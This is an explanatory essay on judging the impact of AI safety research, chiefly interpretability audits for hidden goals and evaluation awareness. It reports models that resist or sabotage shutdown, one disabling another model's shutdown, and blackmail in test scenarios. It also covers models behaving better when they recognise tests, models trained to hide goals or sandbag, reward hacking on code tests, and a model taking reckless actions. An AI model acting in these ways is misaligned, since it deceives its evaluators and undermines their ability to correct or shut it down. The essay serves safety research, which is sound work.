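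*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), a dataset for training AI to predict people's emotional reactions to videos, is a similar case. Its long causal route starts from the claim that emotions are part of what people value. A system that predicts them could therefore give future AIs better objectives than clicks or watch time, and those AIs would then be less likely to pursue something harmful. When asked how the work might hasten the danger, the researchers repeat a point from their answer to the previous question, that it could improve video understanding in general. Elsewhere in the paper they recognise a more worrying possibility, that predicting emotions could make persuasive media more effective. Persuasive AI is one of the failures on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list.

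The least checkable sheet is in Hou and Green's *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023). They argue that AI has to fit the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world at once, that any proposal that ignores these four levels "will be flawed", and that their framework reduces existential risk by "clarifying the preconditions for any real solutions". They may be right, but it's hard to think of an observation that would show they were wrong. Conceptual work can be more specific than this. Their own example is moderating social media posts, so they could have named a moderation team, a rule it might rewrite after using the framework, and a conflict between levels that it would otherwise have missed.

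### North Stars and proxy tasks

Nanda's team plans in three stages. It starts with what it calls a "theory of change", such as "we would like to catch an AI that is scheming against us". It then picks a North Star, an intermediate goal that would clearly help advanced AI go well. Finally, it chooses a proxy task that is measurable on today's models and tracks progress towards the North Star.

One broad aim can have several North Stars. To catch a schemer, researchers might want to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. A suitable proxy task would be to train a model to have a secret goal and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can find it. They might instead want to detect lies. They could then look for cases where a model really has lied, perhaps about faking the results of a software test, and see whether a detector catches the lies.

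The team tests a proxy task by asking whether success at it would convince you that you had made progress on the North Star. If it wouldn't, you need another task. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a set of clumsy lies and miss every strategic one. The team also found a weakness in an actual hidden-goal exercise. The researchers had access to the model's training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, so some of the winning solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. It is unclear whether these solutions would work on a model whose goal arose by accident. The team still thinks the exercise taught the field something.

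How closely a proxy should resemble the future problem is a matter of judgement. Hendrycks and Mazeika favour "microcosms", simpler problems that share important features with the later ones, and warn that too much realism can make a problem impossible to study. Nanda's team is warier of simplicity and holds projects on tiny models to a higher standard, because the quirks of those models may not carry over to the most advanced models. But it accepts artificial restrictions that imitate a real difficulty. For example, researchers could practise working with an AI whose answers people can't judge by agreeing not to look at a model's answers and showing them only to a weaker model. For some problems, the team thinks it is better to wait until the right kind of model exists.

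This sequence is much stricter about evidence than the X-Risk Sheet and much less demanding about everything else. It requires researchers to find something they can measure now, but it has no step for considering possible harms or naming the person who would use the result. Not naming the user may matter less inside a company, where the people who test and release models are colleagues. An outside team would have to add that step.

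### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests

The team's main example is an experiment at Anthropic in 2025. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmailing someone when planted emails make that tempting. According to Nanda's team, the rate of misalignment on these tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and it chose the most ethical action in them.

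Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to try to make Sonnet 4.5 less inclined to think that a situation is staged. In this method, researchers give the model two nearly identical prompts, record how its internal activity differs between them, and subtract that difference while the model works. *Tim Hua's Shortform* mentions a pair in which one prompt calls the scenario fiction and the other calls it real. With the best such adjustment, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. That adjustment came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders, a far more elaborate tool, did no better.

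The North Star was to stop models acting differently when tested, and the proxy task was to suppress one such behaviour in a current model. The full causal route has five links:

1. Some models behave better in tests than in real use, because they recognise the tests.
2. Researchers can suppress that recognition from inside the model.
3. A model that no longer recognises a test behaves as it would in real use.
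4. Testers therefore see misbehaviour that they would have missed.
5. The company retrains the model, restricts it or delays its release.

Sonnet 4.5 was about as good a proxy as researchers could get. It was a leading model that nobody had deliberately trained to recognise tests, and Nanda's team says models had barely been observed recognising them before 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* records that Anthropic tried the method on "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt the model to misbehave, and on longer, multi-turn audits. The results were less uniform than one would expect from the two headline figures. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that steering made the model mention tests much less often, but increased misbehaviour only in some cases.

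The third link is the weakest because the result could have another cause, called a confounder. The adjustment that removes the idea of a test might also affect ideas connected with misbehaviour. In that case, Sonnet 4.5 might never misbehave in real use, and the adjustment itself would have caused the 8%. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers have to check for it. They could apply the same adjustment in ordinary situations that nobody would mistake for a test. If the model started misbehaving there too, the adjustment would be suspect.

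Hua's work suggests another check. He has helped train models to act differently when they think someone is evaluating them. The researchers know how such a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, so they can see whether steering produces that behaviour or a new one. Nanda's team also asks whether the model was recognising tests or just fictional scenarios.

Choosing what to measure is also difficult. Lindsey told Nanda's team that several adjustments completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. A model's silence about a test is therefore poor evidence about what it will do. But researchers can't just keep the adjustment that produces the most blackmail, because they would be selecting for the result they want to measure. Lindsey's solution is to optimise only for suppressing awareness and to treat the rate of misbehaviour as the outcome.

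Readers at the time disagreed about how much of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour was due to the first link. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that its low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", as Fortune (2025) reported. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that awareness was not the main explanation, because the model had also improved in situations where it could not tell a test from real use. Both can be right, since the model may have become safer while the tests exaggerated the improvement.

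A team should keep checking its proxy, because it may not hold for later models. In a report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests because the model so often recognised them, which meant they no longer measured what they were meant to. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 talked about being tested significantly more than earlier models did, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. If the effects stay modest, the first link is weaker for this model than one would expect from how much it talks about being tested, and suppressing awareness would reveal less.

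The fifth link remains the least documented. The experiment helped with an audit before the model's release, but a higher measured rate still has to lead to a decision. The decision about Haiku 4.5 was about what to publish, which matters less than whether to release a model.

Lindsey's team didn't begin with this route either. They wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed more. The orderly version came afterwards, but others can check it just as well, because whether each link holds doesn't depend on when somebody wrote it down.

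### A proxy that copies the difficulty

A smaller project, on concept-ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), shows how to build the real obstacle into a proxy task. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, can teach the wrong behavior when the training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For instance, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them.

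Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by Nanda's team, chose the ability to control what a model learns in such cases as their North Star. Their proxy task was to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every example, without changing the data. Dropping either condition would have made the problem easier than the one they cared about. The model could have learned the right lesson from examples that lacked the cue, or the researchers could have deleted the cue from the data.

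Several methods failed and the researchers changed datasets more than once, but they kept the same goal and the same kind of task. The method that worked finds the parts of the model's internal activity that correspond to an unwanted concept and removes them during fine-tuning. It can, for example, prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. To complete the causal route, the researchers would still have to show that a developer has a cue it can't remove, and that the method works on models as large as the ones that developer trains.

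### One project, described twice

Suppose a team wants a year's funding to study sabotage by AI agents that carry out research. Its first draft reads:

> AI systems are doing a growing share of AI safety research, so it is vital that we can trust their work. We will develop techniques for detecting research sabotage, create a benchmark to measure progress, and share our findings with AI companies and policymakers. This will help make it safe to automate alignment research.

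Nothing here is false, and the project may be excellent. But the team could spend the year well or badly and the paragraph would fit equally well afterwards. The second draft describes the same project:

> The **failure** we want to prevent is that an AI agent running a company's safety tests quietly leaves out the questions that would have exposed a new model's ability to help make a biological weapon, and the company releases the model. The **user** of our tool would be the company's head of testing, who has staff repeat one in ten of the agent's experiments, chosen at random. She told us she would let our tool choose them instead if it caught at least half of the sabotaged ones. The route has five **links**. (1) Another group hides 20 sabotaged experiments among 200, and our tool picks 20 to repeat, at least 10 of which are sabotaged. Random choice would find two on average. (2) The tool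 does as well when the saboteur is an AI agent that knows how the tool works. (3) The head of testing adopts the tool, and her staff repeat the experiments it picks. (4) They get a different result from the agent's and recognise the omission as a serious problem. (5) The company postpones the release, repeats the tests properly, finds the dangerous ability and removes it or adds safeguards. We will **soon** have results, on link 1 after four months and on link 2 after eight, and the head of testing has agreed to a six-week trial after that. We will **end** the project after four months if an ordinary language model, asked only to look for sabotage, catches as many cases as our tool. We will also end it if two different designs fail at link 2. The project could also cause **harms**. Our examples could teach future models how to sabotage research, so we will not put them online. Staff may trust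 the tool and repeat fewer experiments. The tool will also catch honest mistakes, which could speed up AI research of every kind, and we will report how many it finds.

A sceptic can find far more to attack in the second draft. The group hiding the sabotage may be less inventive than a real AI saboteur, in which case success at link 1 would prove little. One manager's promise is weak evidence for link 3, and she could leave the company. The team has no evidence for link 5, which depends on executives it has never met. A funder might turn the project down for any of these reasons, or pay for the first four months and wait for the result.

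## How to test the route link by link

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches courses on AI safety, once gave a talk on how AI could cause a catastrophe and followed it with an introduction to interpretability. Someone in the audience asked what the point of it was. In August 2023, Segerie published *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, which goes through Nanda's longlist and rejects most of it.

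The critique and the replies to it contain five tests that an evaluator can apply to any causal route. The first three are whether a result would support the next link (sufficiency), whether there is a simpler way to the same end (directness), and how complete the success has to be (threshold). The other two are whether anyone would act on the result (use) and whether the work could speed up AI capabilities more than it improves safety (harm).

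Much of the dispute is about auditing for deception, which Segerie took to be the main reason people do interpretability. The route has roughly five links:

1. Researchers work out what parts of a model do.
2. From those parts, an auditor can tell that the model is hiding something.
3. The audit catches deception that cheaper tests miss.
4. It still does so on a leading model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.
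5. The developer changes its plans because of what the auditor found.

### Sufficiency

Nanda suggested that an auditor might recognise deception by looking at random parts of a model, but Segerie could not see how. His example was a circuit, a group of components that together do one job, in the small language model GPT-2. When a sentence has mentioned Mary and John, this circuit makes the model prefer "Mary" as the next word. Segerie reckoned that explaining the whole circuit would take a three-hour video, and the explanation would still leave out why the model was considering those two names.

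If researchers filled in everything that was missing, the first link would hold but would not support the second. They would know how a small model picks a name but be no closer to knowing whether the model lies.

Segerie doubted that examining every circuit would be enough either. If part of a model responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at spotting guns. He also quoted Evan Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when an auditor examines it. A cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model might behave well under supervision because doing so generally helps it achieve its goals. It might start planning to deceive only when it had an opportunity, so an auditor who looked earlier would find no plan.

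A later reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, concedes that understanding a model down to its last component is neither likely nor desirable, but argues that this may not matter. An engineer can check whether a bridge is stable without tracking the crystals in the steel, because the crystals affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. If models are organised in a similar way, deception would be one of a handful of high-level behaviours active at any moment, and a tool could check for it at every word using little compute. The reply presents this as a plausible story and rates none of its stories above 50% likely.

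This defends the second link by changing the first, since researchers would look for the large-scale behaviours instead of studying whichever circuit was easiest. An evaluator can request the same change to any proposal by asking what the team would expect to see in a deceptive model but not in an honest one.

### Directness

Segerie's most general complaint was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better with other methods. For instance, he thought that experts' public statement on AI risk had already done more to get developers to cooperate than interpretability ever would. He also expected that if Google DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, it would have done so through ordinary prompting.

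Two years later, DeepMind's interpretability team took this approach in the shutdown study mentioned earlier, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. The study followed a report from Palisade that several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, as if they had a drive for self-preservation. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a command to fetch maths problems one at a time. On the third request, it was notified that the next request would shut the machine down, before it could hand in its answers. The team counted the model as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately, and ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

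| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance warning, and the shutdown comes only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

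Whenever the model disobeyed the second version, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish its task or at least save its progress, which gave the team the idea for the third. If the model had a survival instinct, the fourth version should have triggered it. The fifth removed the conflict between the two instructions, and the resistance disappeared. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions.

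The simpler method was enough to explain why Gemini resisted in this setting, and it did not require access to the model's internals. Nanda's team now recommends starting every project with methods such as prompting and reading the model's reasoning, and designing something more complicated only when these fail. An evaluator can ask to see the results of those first methods.

However, the answer is narrower than it may seem. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some of which interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. DeepMind found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than its own, so the results depend a good deal on the exact wording. Gemini also often treated the setup as a possible trick. In the second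 version, 89% of the disobedient runs included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

A commenter on the DeepMind study also objected to its interpretation. The model had reasoned that it couldn't finish its task if it was turned off, and the commenter argued that the same reasoning applies to almost any task. Developers can override it with an instruction in one case, but they can't write an instruction for every case. One of the researchers replied that a general drive might still exist, but that this experiment was no longer evidence for it.

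A method that takes little effort may explain one experiment but not the next, so the directness test has to be repeated for each question. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. Gemini 3 Flash still disabled another model's shutdown mechanism after friendly interactions with it.

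### Threshold

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Segerie about the kind of mechanistic interpretability that starts from small components and builds up to an understanding of the whole. He thought it would need to succeed "very ambitiously" to be better than simpler methods at answering a question such as whether a model is secretly deceptive.

He meant that researchers should almost always be able to explain a randomly chosen part of the model well enough to account for 90% of the training that went into it. For a whole model, that means they could use their explanation to build one that performs as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute.

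This is much harder than explaining 90% of a model's performance. Late in training, developers spend a lot of compute on tiny improvements, so an explanation that misses a small part of the performance can miss a large part of what the model learned. Greenblatt guessed that an explanation would have to recover well above 99% of the performance. The best-known work on curve detectors, the parts of an image model that respond to curved lines, had recovered about 50%, which he thought probably corresponded to well under 10% of the training. The researchers had also chosen which parts to explain, whereas the test requires parts picked at random.

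The explanation would also be long. Greenblatt allowed it to be up to 1,000 times shorter than the model, but for a model with a trillion parameters, that is still at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Somebody has to be able to consult it and get answers.

Greenblatt applied this threshold only to the bottom-up approach. He thought methods that look directly for high-level properties had a clearer path to being useful and needed far less success. The threshold therefore depends on the intended use, and a team that changes the use should reset it.

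Many teams never set a target. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can try to label. The features never add up exactly to the original activity, and the team measured its progress by how much it reduced this error. It later realised that it had no idea how small the error had to be. Eliminating the error would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error would let them do. The team learned more when it tried to use the tool. It had predicted that a detector built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. After several such results, the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

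### Use

To test whether research would be useful, an evaluator can write down what the user would do after each possible result. If the actions are all the same, the result has no use. If they differ, the evaluator should also write down what competitors would do in each case, because a good decision by one company may not change the outcome. Segerie quoted Rohin Shah's objection that an audit may stop one developer while another goes ahead.

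Segerie also pointed out how rarely anyone used interpretability in practice. In 2023, no developer had publicly said that it used the techniques on a product such as ChatGPT. The image generator Stable Diffusion filtered out forbidden pictures just by measuring how similar each one was to a list of taboo concepts. Segerie also organised two hackathons on finding the misleading cues that models learn from their data. He strongly encouraged participants to try interpretability tools, but none did. He admitted that this was weak evidence, and it probably reflects the tools of 2023 more than the idea of interpretability. But if people with the right problem and free access to a tool still ignore it, a team should know why before it writes "developers adopt the tool" as a link.

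The usual answer to Shah is that a finding can influence people outside the company. *Returning to ARC*, for example, says that detecting misalignment is important because it could motivate developers to address it or provide a basis for regulation. This deals with the competitor who goes ahead, but it makes the route longer, because a regulator has to hear of the finding, believe it and have the power to act before the competitor's release. A team that relies on this answer should add those links and test them like the others.

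### Harm

Segerie argued that interpretability could help people build more capable AI, and that this might be easier than using it for safety, because capabilities researchers have clear measures of success and safety researchers mostly don't. One of his examples was the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional predictions before it has finished computing. The concrete application he knew of was a very similar method that made models run faster.

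His other main example was the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers used this knowledge to design better model architectures. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), a linguist at Stanford, cites the same example as a success. He was answering people who say that interpretability never improves anything, and he recommended that the field pursue more successes of this kind. The two men can both be right about the facts and still disagree about whether the discovery helped, because better architectures are good for someone who wants better models but bad for someone who wants time to make them safe. Anyone who proposes a theory of impact should say which of these aims they are assuming.

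The size of the effect is harder to establish. Segerie quoted a researcher who had once doubted the danger because they had seen only two papers in which interpretability led to more capable language models, both from the same laboratory. The researcher had since become more worried, because trial and error becomes too expensive as models get larger, and companies may look to interpretability for ideas instead.

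Segerie also feared false confidence. For instance, researchers had shown that most techniques for highlighting the pixels behind an image model's decision were misleading, although the pictures looked convincing. An evaluator can ask the team what its tool shows when there is nothing to find.

### Testing the critic

The critic's arguments need testing too. Shah replied that two of Segerie's objections to interpretability apply to any technique for building aligned models, so they can't show that interpretability is worse than the alternatives. The objections were that the work could also improve capabilities, and that a model trained against a tool may learn to fool the tool. Shah suspected that Segerie really wanted a very long pause in AI progress, and wished Segerie had called the post something like "against almost every theory of impact of alignment".

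Segerie had partly anticipated this. He noted that some of his points were not specific to interpretability, and described his own agenda as slowing AI down through a culture of safety, ideally for a couple of decades. Whether Shah's reply succeeds therefore depends on which options a funder is comparing. A funder choosing between two technical projects can ignore an objection that counts equally against both, but one choosing between technical research and work on regulation has to consider it.

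Shah also defended a looser way of planning. He said he didn't usually reason backwards from distant uses to today's experiments, and saw interpretability mainly as a bet on creating new abilities that other safety methods could use. In debate, for instance, two AIs argue before a judge, and each might use interpretability to criticise the other's private reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Shah then applied the directness test to his own example, and said it was unclear how much interpretability would add to ordinary cross-examination.

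But he did not want researchers to apply the directness test to everything. He was keen on using interpretability for practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, even where another method would do better. A researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at the task, so the task is a useful check on their understanding. Such a project fails the directness test as a route to impact but is still useful as practice, and its proposal should say that practice is its purpose.

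Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, was considering doing more interpretability work and read the critique to see if it would change his mind, but it mostly didn't. He thought much of the critique amounted to claiming that existing work was unimpressive, which is weak evidence against a theory of impact because people can do better work. He still wanted anyone considering the field to read the critique.

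Demski is right that a poor record doesn't show that a route is impossible. But the record is evidence of how long a link will take, and a method is useless if it arrives after the danger. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* treats the risk of arriving too late as the most important objection. It agrees that very advanced AI will probably arrive before researchers have even rough tools for tracking deception from the inside, though it says the field is not as far behind as many people believe.

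The same essay says that one plausible story is enough to refute a blanket objection. That is fair if the objection is that interpretability can't work, but a funder needs to know more, because almost every project has a plausible story. The essay acknowledges that its stories don't show that interpretability is more important than testing models from outside or getting countries to cooperate.

Segerie's complaint that too many researchers were working on interpretability has held up best. At the end of one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability. Even Richard Ngo, who thought it was a mistake to demand foreseeable uses from novel science, agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

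### The record since 2023

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested the second link directly. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (getting high scores in ways its trainers did not want), and then trained it to conceal that objective. They gave the model to four teams of researchers who did not know what the objective was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

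So auditors can discover a hidden goal in a model that won't admit to it. It is less clear that they need to understand the model's internals to do so, since some of the winning solutions in this exercise amounted to searching the training documents. However, Nanda's team counts extracting a hidden goal among the things sparse autoencoders have been good for. The exercise also covered only one model with one goal, and it can't be repeated with the same teams once they know the answer.

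Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each had one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, and further training had taught it not to confess. The agent could chat with the model and, in most versions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it investigated each model sixteen times with each tool.

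This tests the third link, and the results were poor for interpretability. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write varied openings of a text, had the model continue them, and showed the agent the results. Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models. They made almost no difference for another group, and the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them on the models trained hardest not to confess.

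One such tool, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

Individual cases were more encouraging. On one of the models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent noticed the bias in one of sixteen runs using chat alone. It noticed in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because the tool found features related to regulation and criticism of governments. But it noticed in fifteen with either of two tools that didn't examine the model's internals.

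The experiment also shows how a route can fail between two links that each seem sound. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. The sparse autoencoder gave the investigator agent a good clue, features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeatedly found that a tool could produce the right evidence without the investigator reaching the right conclusion. They used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

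Auditors did worse still against people who were trying to beat them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The other team had to say which. It classified one model correctly, and two after it was allowed more methods. Detectors that read the models' internals looked promising but also raised false alarms.

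On models with planted faults, the second link has held in some cases and failed in others, and the third has mostly failed. These results support Segerie's doubts about directness. Potts, who is far friendlier to the field, reached a similar view in August 2025. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users extremely, OpenAI's staff noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, interpretability played no part.

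But a simpler method passes the directness test only while it works, and one of Segerie's own alternatives has become weaker. He thought a model's written reasoning would be far easier to monitor than its internals, because the first AIs of roughly human ability would have to write out any elaborate plan. He gave the hypotheses behind this about a 60% chance of being true, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed them, gave them 20%. According to Lindsey, newer models do more of their thinking unwritten, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Outside tests can also stop working, as they did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognise them.

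Anthropic now uses interpretability when it audits its leading models, which nobody was publicly known to do in 2023. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware, as it acted, that it was doing something wrong. This affects how to fix the behavior, because a model that doesn't know the rules needs different training from one that knowingly breaks them.

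By November the company had a regular procedure. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of the automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model privately thought it was being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that this belief had affected the model's behavior. The blogger cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

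cheema's complaint is that the number stops one step short. Readers learn how often the model's suspicion influenced its choices, but not whether it behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. They therefore can't tell how far to discount the rest of the audit. Anthropic seems able to find out. According to Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, it had already studied whether suppressing this kind of unspoken awareness changed the behaviour of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

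The tools' output is also becoming easier to read, which could help with the trouble Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had. Older tools produced output that trained researchers had to interpret, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary text.

All this shows that the methods run on leading models and produce findings, but not yet that the fourth link holds. Researchers can check an auditor's answer when they planted the goal themselves, but they have no known answer to check against when an auditor reports that Mythos 5 knew it was misbehaving. If an audit finds no hidden goal in a leading model, there may be none, or the tool may have missed it. Better test models with planted faults would help somewhat, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults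 that arise on their own.

Some evidence supports the last link, though not for interpretability. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The company had become less certain after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, which it discussed in an August risk report. Evidence of misbehaviour can therefore change a developer's official judgement. But this evidence came from the models' behaviour, and the company still released the new model. To test Shah's worry, a developer would have to hold back a model because of something an auditor found inside it, and its competitors would have to know why and decide what to do with their own models.

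## Putting numbers on a route, and how far judges agree

An evaluator who has tested a route link by link usually describes the results in words, calling one link solid and another doubtful. These descriptions are hard to combine, because a route with four links that each sound fairly likely can still be unlikely to work. Two evaluators who both call a link "plausible" may also mean 20% and 70%. Giving each link a probability makes such differences visible, although the final figure always looks more exact than it is.

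### A worked example

Suppose a team is developing a method for finding hidden goals in models, and a company will one day train a model whose hidden goal would lead to a catastrophe. The table gives invented estimates of how likely the method is to prevent that catastrophe.

| Link | Estimate | All 0.1 lower | All 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works on the models that matter | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
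| The developer uses it | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| It finds what other checks miss | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The finding prevents the harm | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **All four links hold** | **2%** | **0.5%** | **5.4%** |

Each estimate after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that the link holds if all the earlier ones have held. Before anyone knows whether the method works, an evaluator might give it a 0.25 chance of being used. But the estimate in the table should be the chance that a developer uses the method if it works, which is higher. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.25 would double-count the doubt about whether the method works.

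Nobody can say with confidence whether a link that lies years ahead has a probability of 0.4 or 0.5. Yet errors of that size make the highest total more than ten times the lowest if they all go the same way. They often will, because someone hopeful about one link tends to be hopeful about the rest.

The smallest estimate, the chance of finding what other checks miss, deserves the most attention. Changing it by 0.1 in either direction moves the total to between 1% and 3%, while the same change in the chance that the developer uses the method moves it only to between 1.6% and 2.4%. Researchers can also study the smallest estimate now. In the experiments with planted behaviours described earlier, tools that read a model's internals added little to an investigator's success. There is much less evidence about what a developer would do with a finding.

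The table also shows that if the team's method were certain to work, the total would rise from 2% to 5%. To raise it further, somebody would have to improve one of the other links.

### How much of the total the project earns

The team can claim only part of the 2%, because other people are also working on hidden goals. Without this project, there might still be a 0.3 chance of a working method, which would make the total 1.5%. The project therefore adds 0.5 percentage points, and reporting 2% in a proposal would overstate its contribution by a factor of four.

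Even this figure assumes that somebody trains the dangerous model. If the chance of that is 10%, the project lowers the overall risk by 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a funder may still consider that good value for a few salaries. But the funder has to compare the project with other uses of the money, and the comparison is misleading if one team reports its own contribution and another reports its whole field's.

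A small benefit is also easy to cancel. Half a percentage point is one chance in 200. The project would do as much harm as good if there were also one chance in 200 that the developer trusts a clean result from the new method and skips an older test that would have caught the model.

### Why more routes may add little

Researchers often respond to a low figure by pointing out other ways their work could help. For example, a more promising method could stop a release, persuade a regulator, or show developers which training methods produce hidden goals. All three uses require the method to work, which has a probability of 0.3. If it does, each use succeeds with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others.

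Suppose three routes depend on the same method, which has a 30% chance of working. If it works, each route has an independent 50% chance of succeeding, so each has a 15% chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.3 × (1 − 0.5³), or 26%. Treating the routes as fully independent would give 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, which is too high because all three fail together if the method doesn't work.

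A fourth route of the same kind would raise this to 28%, and no number of added routes could raise it above 30%. If the team instead raised the method's chance of working from 0.3 to 0.4, the original three routes would give 35%. A team with several uses in mind will therefore often gain more by improving the method than by thinking of another use.

### What the calculation leaves out

An exploratory project may have no links to multiply. Suppose a team wants to understand a strange pattern in how models store facts, and the work has a 5% chance of opening a route nobody has thought of. If that route would be worth 10 percentage points, the expected value is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5 points, the same as for the hidden-goals project. But an evaluator who counts only named links would give the exploratory project zero.

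The evaluator could add a line for unforeseen benefits, but any team can write "5%" and "10 points" on that line, and nobody can check either number by looking at the route. If the chance is 1% instead of 5%, the project is worth a fifth as much. The hidden-goals project could have unforeseen benefits too, so the evaluator would have to add the same line to every proposal.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

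Some people object to the multiplication itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that one can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His example comes from American politics.

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies out to slightly less than 2%. By the following March, Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while bettors on prediction markets put it at about 74%.

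Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that people make with such lists. The most important is that they don't properly condition later estimates on success at the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the last two should look easier. Yudkowsky adds that people find this adjustment hard even when they know they should make it, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than experiencing one.

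People also forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage, and they prefer moderate probabilities. The market's 74% implied roughly 90% for one of Trump's remaining stages and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident from a commentator. If people won't give probabilities that high, every added stage lowers the overall probability, which gives a sceptic a reason to add more.

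*Multiple stage fallacy*, a milder account of the same case, says Silver's low starting figure may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The clearer error was to think that if Trump passed four stages, he would still have at best an even chance at each of the other two.

All three mistakes can occur with a theory of impact. If a large developer adopts a tool for finding hidden goals, it probably takes hidden goals seriously, and so is more likely than the average developer to act on what the tool finds. An evaluator who assumes today's average developer at every link will underestimate the overall probability. The route may also succeed even if one link fails, for example if the developer ignores the finding but an employee reports it to a regulator.

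Writers should split a link when its halves need different evidence, but the preference for moderate numbers can then make their estimates inconsistent. Suppose an evaluator gives "the developer uses it" 0.5, then splits it into five smaller steps and gives each 0.8. Multiplied together, the steps come to only 0.33. Each would need about 0.87 to match the original estimate. The evaluator should then decide which estimate to change. Splitting the link may have exposed a real obstacle, or the evaluator may have chosen 0.8 only because 0.87 felt too confident.

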